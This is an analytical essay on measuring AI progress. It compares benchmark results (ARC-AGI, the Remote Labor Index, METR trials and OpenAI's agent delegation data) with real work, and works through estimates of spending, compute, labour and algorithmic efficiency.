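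The last check is how much a model learns during a task. An assessor can have it play ten games while keeping its notes from one to the next, then ten more with its memory wiped before each. If it wins 30% of the games without memory and 33% of the last few with it, it has learned very little, even if 30% is a good score. Having people play the same ten games provides a comparison. Changing some of the rules afterwards shows whether the player has understood the game or only found a sequence of moves that works.

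### Closing gaps or a missing ability?

An optimist can say that models have gaps in particular fields, which developers close once they work on them. A sceptic can say that models lack a general ability to learn new things from little experience, and that developers keep compensating for this one field at a time.

The speed of the patching supports the optimistic view. It took five years for a model to clearly beat the average crowd worker on ARC-AGI-1, and less than a year on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Judgment doesn't seem out of reach either. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides evidence that simple fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments. If a little training is enough, the model probably had much of the ability already.

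In February 2026 a model scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, but in March the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A sceptic can argue that a person who had really learned to pick up unfamiliar rules would not have dropped so far, but the drop is weaker evidence than it looks because the designers of each version looked for tasks that people could do and current models couldn't. Any test built that way starts near zero, even if such tasks are becoming rarer.

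Fairer evidence would come from new kinds of task chosen without first trying them on models. If first scores on such tasks rise from one generation of models to the next, generality is increasing. If they stay low while scores on older tests climb, the sceptic is right, and every new field will need its own training data. It would also help to know how much extra training each gap takes to close, but developers seldom publish this.

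For now, the optimist has the better case wherever developers can obtain graded examples, which seems to include philosophy once experts have rated enough arguments. The sceptic's case is strongest on learning on the job. If a model clearly improved from game to game on EBR-bench, and its developer hadn't trained it on similar games, that would be stronger evidence against the sceptic than proving another hundred theorems.

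## Comparing benchmark scores with paid and everyday work

Even when no developer has trained for a test, somebody has written down the question, supplied everything needed to answer it and decided in advance how to mark the result. In paid work, doing this preparation is often a large part of the job.

### What a benchmark has to leave out

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to test AI on the broad range of work that freelancers do online. Their exclusions show how hard it is to cover that range. They left out work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring, and work that depends on a team, such as project management. They also left out open-ended contracts, work on a client's live systems, and work whose quality becomes clear only later, such as improving a website's search ranking.

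Goals at work are often unclear. A client who wants "a more modern logo" may only work out what she means after rejecting two drafts. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem because the professional who did each job also supplied a complete brief, and the instructions forbid the AI from asking questions.

Benchmarks also leave out context, such as which customer complained last year or why nobody edits a certain file. Automatic checks miss some kinds of quality, too. Developers in a METR trial said that their code quality and the amount of documentation they wrote differed depending on whether they used AI. A test that checks only whether code works would miss these differences.

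The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the essential but hard-to-formalise "interstitial" work between tasks. Software teams that already let AI write nearly all their code deliver moderately faster, he says, but it remains unclear how much their users have gained. People could hand over more of the work if models learn to specify tasks themselves, but a benchmark of specified tasks can't show whether that is happening.

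### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and found 43 suitable. They bought 550 samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

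Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass by majority vote is called the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. Evaluators judged nearly half of all AI submissions poor in quality and more than a third incomplete. Some videos ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported much higher pass rates in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

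| Model or agent | Results published | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The ECI had ranked the last three models in the same order, but nobody could have predicted from it that Fable 5.2 would complete twice as many projects as the other two. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the general point that a higher benchmark score is evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better.

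The rate of 41.3% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way because the sample has only 240 projects. Excluding work that involves clients or teams probably raises the rate, since such work is harder. Other exclusions lower it, such as content writing, which Mazeika and colleagues dropped because AI could already do much of it. The judging may also have become more lenient in effect. In 2025 an evaluation took 11 minutes on average, which was enough to notice a corrupt file but may not be enough to find a subtle error in a set of building plans.

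Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of their total value ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it completed paid less than average.

The rise still makes a large practical difference. Suppose a client with a $200 project tries an AI first, spends $30 on running it and checking the result, and hires a freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, the expected cost is 30 + 0.975 × 200 = $225, more than the freelancer alone. At 41.3%, it is 30 + 0.587 × 200 = $147. In this example, trying the AI first saves money once its success rate exceeds 15%, which the best agents passed between the two sets of results.

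### Developers with and without AI

A more direct way to measure AI's value at work is to have people do their usual tasks with and without it. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Good benchmark results evidently didn't guarantee faster work, since o3, released that April, had a 50% time horizon of two hours on METR's own benchmark.

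That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025, so METR began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero (38% less to 9% more, and 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers even these figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

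A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves no time on six of them and 80% of the time on the other four, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks, the trial covers 70 hours of work, which AI cuts to 62, and the measured saving is only 11%.

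Measuring time had also become harder because developers often did something else while an agent worked. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Work that researchers hand over

AI companies can observe their own staff without setting up a trial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how often coding agents complete the tasks the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the shares of tasks agents finished without human intervention.

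| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied more by type of work than these averages suggest. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that required writing code to run and serve models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers also criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop".

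The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an AI classifier judged the outcomes of these tasks and that the charts excluded uncertain cases. OpenAI has since updated the method. The September edition also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks alone, their success rate would have been above 70% including tasks completed with human help. Much of the agents' shortfall may therefore have come from difficulty working without help.

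OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose agents have only two kinds of task, with success rates of 79% and 25%. If the easier kind grows from 20% to 40% of the total, overall success rises from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data show more monitoring of training runs, which is an easier kind of task, but also more high-level and long tasks, which should lower the success rate. Comparing success rates within each length band already accounts for longer tasks, though not for other changes in difficulty. A change in the mix of tasks could explain part of the increase, but it would have to be enormous to explain a doubling.

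### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that such figures contradict forecasts based on METR's benchmark. He estimates models' 80% time horizons from their ECI scores and compares them with the 80% horizons implied by delegated work. The benchmark-based estimate is 33 times the delegated-work horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. He takes the Google data from the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

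Naam also gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the workplace horizons, and multiplying those by 33 and 41 gives the benchmark-based horizons of the companies' own models. This assumes that he used the same workplace estimates in both comparisons.

| | OpenAI | Google |
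|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at work | 26.7 hours ÷ 133 = 12 minutes | 26.7 hours ÷ 177 = 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based horizon of its own models | 12 minutes × 33 = 6.6 hours | 9 minutes × 41 = 6.2 hours |

OpenAI's success rates provide a rough check. The midpoints of its two length bands, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. Success falls from 46% to 35% between them, a drop of 0.46 in log odds. The log odds of 80% success are 1.55 higher than those of 46%. At the same rate, reaching 80% would require halving the 2.8-hour task length 1.55 ÷ 0.46 = 3.4 times, to about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12.

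The same method gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, and it can be repeated for March.

| OpenAI's horizon at work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam says the gap between benchmarks and work is widening, and this calculation supports him at 80% success. At 50%, however, the horizon at work doubled about every five months, not much slower than the doubling every 131 days that METR found for models released since 2023. The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the success rates because they lie far below the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

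### Testing the ratio

One of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert from. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year while time horizons double every 131 days, five points correspond to about one doubling. GPT-6 Astra scored six points lower on software engineering than on mathematics, so choosing one subject over the other would change its estimated horizon by a factor of about 2.3. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error in METR's human times could raise or lower the horizon by the same factor. Even if both errors had inflated the benchmark figure, a ratio of 33 would fall only to about 6.

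The comparison can also be made without the ECI. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is four to six times the 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI, although OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist finds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, that Anthropic's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025 and now rise faster than OpenAI's. Such a lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with work at OpenAI and Google. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched the models for those. Anthropic could settle the question for its own work by publishing success rates by task length. According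 to The Rundown AI, it instead reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. That figure includes work under human supervision and can't be converted into a horizon.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to make a hopeless idea work. If 20% of delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80% of them. If the share is 15%, agents completed 54% of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 41% in the longer one, and the 80% horizon rises from 16 to 33 minutes. Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80% horizon has hardly moved, since better models don't make them possible. Excluding impossible tasks makes sense when measuring ability but not when predicting savings, because an employer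 still has to pay for the attempts.

Differences in how people estimate task length may add to the gap. METR times newcomers to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows it, they will be shorter for the same task. If newcomers take twice as long, the ratio halves again.

Changes in what staff delegate affect the ratio's trend more than its value at a given moment. The success rate will rise as staff learn what agents do well and fall as they become more ambitious in what they delegate. Either change could make the horizon at work grow faster or slower than the agents' ability.

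Several of these corrections would each change the ratio by a factor of about two, and three of them together would cut it from 33 to about 4. Benchmarks clearly give longer horizons than delegated work, but the true ratio could be anywhere from a few to a few dozen. Naam's evidence that progress at work is slow depends on the 80% threshold, so it is weaker than his evidence of a gap.

### Discounting a benchmark result

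Suppose a company wants to know how much of a 40-hour job a new model could take over. The new model scores 90% on a coding benchmark. An older model scored 80% on the same benchmark and completed 40% of the tasks the company's staff gave it.

1. Count only the hours that staff could hand over as written tasks. If these make up 28 of the 40 hours, people keep the other 12 whatever the score.
2. Work out the older model's discount in log odds. Its 80% on the benchmark is 1.39 and its 40% at work is −0.41, a difference of 1.79 before rounding.
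3. Apply the discount to the new model. Its 90% is 2.20, which leaves 0.41, or 60% at work.
4. Allow for gains that don't carry over. The new model gained 0.81 on the benchmark. If only 45% of that gain carries over to the company's tasks, it will complete 49% of them.
5. Subtract the time spent on checking. Completing 49% to 60% of the tasks saves 14 to 17 hours. If checking takes a fifth of the time that each task used to take, it costs 5.6 hours, so the net saving is 8 to 11 hours.

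Multiplying 40 hours by 90% would have given a prediction of 36 hours. The company should also repeat the calculation for each kind of work, because the discount varies between them, with OpenAI's ranging from 25% to 79%. Where a mistake would be expensive, the company should replace the average success rate with the rate on tasks that staff would trust the model to do alone.

A company without records from an older model needs to run its own trial. METR's experience suggests drawing tasks at random from the backlog, so that nobody can hold back those where AI would help most. The company should randomly choose which of these tasks staff may use AI for, and count the hours they spend correcting AI's output as well as the hours they save.

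## Counting the money, computing power, people and years

The rate of progress is calculated by dividing the measures of ability in the previous sections by an input. Counting the wrong thing can make that input wrong by a factor of ten. In 2025, for example, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips, while the five leading laboratories spent roughly $20 billion to $28 billion on computing for research. A journalist could describe either figure as "the money going into AI".

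### Four kinds of spending

Capital spending pays for things that last, such as buildings, power equipment and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up this spending from the quarterly accounts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. That quarter's spending equalled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about $250 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also finds that spending has nearly tripled in two years. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out every other company.

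Research spending covers salaries and the computing used for experiments and training. Serving costs cover the computing used to answer users' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from companies that buy them as capital spending, so adding Amazon's chip purchases to Anthropic's rent counts the same chips twice.

Laboratories rarely publish their research spending, so this is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on computing in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had 3.5 times OpenAI's computing power in December 2025. At OpenAI's cost per unit, the five would have spent $56 billion that year. This is probably too high, because Anthropic ended the year with 68% of OpenAI's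 computing power but spent only a little over 40% as much on computing during the year. If the other three paid at Anthropic's rate, the total falls to about $41 billion. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training. If the others did too, the five spent $20 billion to $28 billion on computing for those purposes.

The cost of one training run is much smaller again, and people often confuse it with the cost of developing a model.

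### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the figure without that qualification and compared it with the billions that American companies were investing in data centres.

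Final training runs are usually a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was between 9.6% and 22.6%, its research computing cost between $25 million and $58 million. Epoch AI reports that staff at the two Chinese companies cost 34% to 39% as much as research computing. At the same ratio, staff would raise DeepSeek's total to between $33 million and $81 million.

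| What the figure covers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | $5.6 million |
| All research computing | $25–58 million |
| Research computing and staff | $33–81 million |
| Buying the 2,048 chips used | $61 million |

The last row assumes $30,000 per chip, Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers paid in 2023 for a similar Nvidia chip, the H100. It leaves out servers and buildings, and DeepSeek could reuse the chips for other models.

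The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what someone who already knew how to do the run would spend to repeat it. It is reasonable to compare it with the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024, although that sum covers several models. Comparing it with the cost of a data centre makes no sense.

### Estimating operations

Analysts usually estimate the compute of a training run from the hardware:

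operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. The rest is lost while chips wait for data or for each other. DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, and Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed with these at 1.513 × 10^15 operations a second. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours are 1.0 × 10^10 chip-seconds, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for this kind of training, which gives between 2.3 × 10^24 and 5.3 × 10^24 operations.

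A second method uses the model's weights and training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text), with two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weight. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The product, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is within the first range and implies a utilisation of 22%.

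The same run would have a utilisation of 33% if measured against the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers. An analyst who combines the peak for one number format with the utilisation for the other gets an answer wrong by a factor of 1.5.

### How fast compute is growing

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. Most of these estimates have a 90% interval whose upper end is about twice its lower end.

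The first, second, fourth and fifth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The others come from separate analyses of training time and installed capacity.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Not stated |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 2020 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023 |
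| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | 3.3× | 2022 |

The first, second and fourth rates are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in training compute came from spending more and a quarter from better value for money. The total computing power of all chips has grown faster than new sales, partly because sales grew about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow to that rate.

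The fivefold rate for training runs is less certain for recent models. Epoch AI has little data on closed models released after early 2025, and in mid-2026 the largest run it knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest run also may not reflect a laboratory's total effort. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total computing power was growing about fourfold a year.

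Final training runs took a small share of OpenAI's spending on computing power. In 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research computing, including final runs, and $1.8 billion on serving users. About two thirds of the total went to experiments and other research, a quarter to serving, and 7% to final training. In 2025 research and serving each took about half. If final runs still made up a tenth of research computing, the split was 45% experiments, 5% final training and 50% serving. Final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

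Peak speed also doesn't capture some improvements in running AI models for users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold.

### People, and agents that do part of their work

A headcount is easy to misread because companies define jobs differently. In OpenAI's account of its own research, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Total staff numbers are easier to find (Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* points to a database of them), but they include salespeople and lawyers.

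Researchers also differ greatly in how much they contribute. Economists often adjust for this by weighting workers by pay. Suppose a laboratory has 900 researchers earning $300,000 and 100 earning $1.5 million. Its wage bill is $420 million, so its staff count as 1,400 researchers at the lower salary. If a rival's offers push the top salaries to $3 million, the same people count as 1,900, although they do no more work. Pay-weighted figures for 2025 need particular care, because Meta was offering top researchers very large pay packages that year.

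AI agents now do some of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. By October, Epoch AI found that its researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, so the ratio is probably much higher now.

OpenAI's research labour had not necessarily quadrupled, because an hour of agent time may produce far more or far less than an hour of human work. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than agent use, because computing power and the tasks that agents do worst become bottlenecks. In spring 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd cites this estimate in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and reckons that such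 a gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Raising the productivity gain to the power 0.4 reproduces Todd's result, since 1.6^0.4 is 1.21. For the fourfold gain estimated by Anthropic's staff, the same formula gives 1.7, which is consistent with the company's view that the overall effect would be less than twofold.

An assessor who counts agents' work as labour should subtract the computing they use from the compute total, to avoid counting it twice. In August, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used over $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay.

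### Which year to start from

Calendar time is the easiest input to measure, but the calculated pace of progress depends heavily on the starting year. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025. The table shows the average pace from four possible starting years, assuming AI scored zero in each.

| Start | Event | Years to GPT-5 | Points per year | Years to gain the other 43 points |
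|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dartmouth summer project | 69 | 0.8 | 52 |
| 2012 | A neural network, AlexNet, wins an image-recognition contest | 13 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models | 8 | 7.1 | 6 |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 | 5 | 11.4 | 4 |

The last column shows how much the choice matters. It isn't a forecast, because the pace of progress may not be steady. The assumption of a zero score is weakest for 2020, because GPT-3 could already write fluent text.

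Counting from 1956 helps to judge whether the field as a whole has justified the effort put into it, including the work that Lighthill criticised. Counting from 2012 or 2017 measures the progress of a particular method. Counting from 2020 is reasonable for studying how language models improve with scale, but it leaves out the resources used on every approach that failed before researchers found one that worked.

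The starting year makes much less difference to total compute. When a quantity grows fivefold a year, the latest year accounts for 80% of everything used so far, and the latest two years for 96%. The total for the 70 years since 1956 is therefore almost the same as the total for the six years since 2020. The growth rate also changes little with the starting year. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

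### Errors that distort the totals

An assessor who counts spending or chip sales may include computing power that isn't yet running. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its running costs at $0.9 billion a year. Building one takes about two years, so much of the money is spent before the site starts running. Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

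Counting all of a laboratory's computing power as research becomes less accurate as more people use AI. OpenAI's total computing power rose about 4.5-fold during 2025, but the share used for research fell from roughly three quarters in 2024 to half. Its computing power for research therefore only about tripled.

Spending figures also understate growth in computing power when prices fall. Buyers spent five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023, after inflation, but got nearly 12 times the computing power. Applying a fixed yearly discount wouldn't reliably correct for this, because price trends can reverse. According to Todd, the price of renting chips had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

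Ignoring the delay between spending and results causes a subtler error. If an input grows by a factor of g each year and takes L years to produce results, dividing this year's progress by this year's input overstates the input behind that progress by a factor of g^L. Denain and Wu account for the delay by matching a company's spending with the models it released one quarter later. For compute growing fivefold a year, ignoring a one-quarter delay overstates the input by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5. For capital spending that grows 70% a year and takes two years to produce results, the factor is 2.9. If the delay is constant, ignoring it makes progress per dollar look too low by the same factor every year, so the trend isn't distorted unless spending growth changes.

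### Inputs in 2023 and 2025

Epoch AI's data on chip sales run from 2023 to 2025, so these are convenient years to compare.

| Input | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | $39 billion | $196 billion | 5.0× |
| Computing power of those chips (H100-equivalents) | 1.3 million | 15.7 million | 11.9× |
| OpenAI's computing power in December (H100-equivalents) | 103,000 | 1.74 million | 17× |
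| OpenAI's data-centre power in December | 0.2 GW | 1.9 GW | 9.5× |
| Years since 1956 | 67 | 69 | 1.03× |
| Years since 2020 | 3 | 5 | 1.7× |

Adding up the spending on every type of chip in the four quarters of each year gives the first row. For the second, each spending figure is multiplied by that chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. The sum of the results, divided by $26,000, gives the second row. In the first quarter of 2023, for example, the sum is 0.76 × 0.63 + 1.83 × 0.80 + 1.19 × 1.28 = 3.47, or $3.47 billion, which is the price of about 133,000 H100s in 2025.

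The same calculation for 2024 gives 5 million H100-equivalents. The three years total 22 million, reasonably close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The third and fourth rows come from Epoch AI's estimates and OpenAI's disclosures.

A row for people would have to cover the same companies and use the same definition of a researcher in both years. AI agents need a separate row, because adding their hours to the headcount would overstate the number of people working in 2025.

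## Working out how much progress each unit of input buys

Between 2023 and 2025, the computing power of the AI chips sold each year grew twelvefold, and developers also learned to get more out of each chip. Dividing progress by compute alone would credit the chips with both improvements. Effective compute keeps them apart:

E = A × C

C is the physical compute used to train a model, and A is the efficiency of the methods and data compared with a chosen starting date. If A is 3, developers need a third of the operations they would have needed at the start. E is the product of C and A, so if C grows 4.5-fold a year and A grows threefold, E grows 13.5-fold.

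Growth in E is easier to compare with an index such as the ECI when it is counted in tenfold steps. A yearly rise of 13.5-fold is log₁₀ 13.5 = 1.13 steps, so an index that gains 15 points a year gains 15 ÷ 1.13, or about 13 points, per tenfold rise in E. This figure depends heavily on A, which nobody can observe directly.

### Estimating efficiency

Analysts infer A by comparing the compute that models from different dates needed to reach the same score. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and has an ECI of 126. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took a sixth as many and scores 133 in Epoch AI's September data. A sixfold reduction in 21 months is about 2.7-fold a year, and the true gain was larger because V3 also scores seven points higher.

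Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the general version of this method "lines on a graph". An analyst picks a narrow range of scores, finds the models that reached it with the least compute, and fits a line to their compute over time. Few models qualify, so the estimated rate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 5^12, or 244 million-fold, reduction per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, averages many such lines to reach the estimate in its title.

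Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, used a statistical model instead:

capability = k × ln C + b

Here k is the return to compute with methods held fixed, and b rises as methods improve. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But each family has only four models, and the result depends heavily on the family used, with Llama 2 alone giving a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 alone a factor of 20.

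The paper's k can be converted into ECI points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 points. A tenfold rise in compute therefore adds about 9 points. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's extra seven points were equivalent to another factor of 5.7 in compute, which brings its total efficiency gain over GPT-4 to about 34-fold, or 7-fold a year.

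Experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Because these gains overlapped, together they cut compute about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give. The experiment left out synthetic data and everything after pre-training, and it used at most 10^19 operations per model, so it probably understates progress at the frontier.

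| Estimate of growth in A | Method | Central figure per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Earlier study by Ho and others (2024) | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho | Judgment, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Lines on a graph | 60× | Not comparable |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, can cut training compute thirtyfold or more, but that figure excludes the compute used to create the larger model. Distillation makes it easier to catch up with the leading developers but doesn't raise the highest ability anyone can reach. Estimates based on developers who are catching up therefore tend to be higher than the rate at which the leaders improve.

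The term "algorithmic progress" may also misdescribe the gains that remain after subtracting compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of them come from improvements in data, and Patel and Han's results support him at small scale. The distinction matters for forecasts because developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so many times.

### The calculation with current figures

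The ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year, and the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. The table shows how many ECI points each tenfold rise in E corresponded to under different assumptions about A.

| Growth in A | Growth in E | Tenfold steps per year | ECI points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 1.00 | 14.0 |
| 3× | 15× | 1.18 | 11.9 |
| 6× | 30× | 1.48 | 9.5 |
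| 10× | 50× | 1.70 | 8.2 |
| 50× | 250× | 2.40 | 5.8 |

Ho's best guess of tenfold growth gives about 8 points, and his 80% interval gives a range of about 6 to 14. Faster improvement in methods means fewer points per unit of effective compute, because the same 14 points are spread over more growth in effective compute.

The figure for C is also uncertain. Ho notes that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If C has lately only doubled each year and a tenfold step adds 9 points, methods must have improved about 17-fold a year to produce the observed rise. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026, after fitting the 14-point trend, so later scores may not fit this calculation.

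A steady rise on the index requires exponential growth in E. At 8.2 points per tenfold step, another 25 points would take a thousandfold increase, which current growth rates would produce in less than two years. If methods stopped improving, fivefold annual growth in compute would add under 6 points a year. If compute also stopped growing, the index would stop rising.

### When efficiency depends on scale

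In the formula E = A × C, A is the same for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of the improvements together cut it by less than a factor of 10.

Replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer saved proportionally more compute at larger scales. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and about 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers split compute between larger models and more text. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, these two changes reduced the compute needed 352-fold and 3.7-fold, and all other changes reduced it 2.6-fold. The combined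 reduction since 2012 is roughly 3,400-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and others had found a 22,000-fold reduction over the same period.

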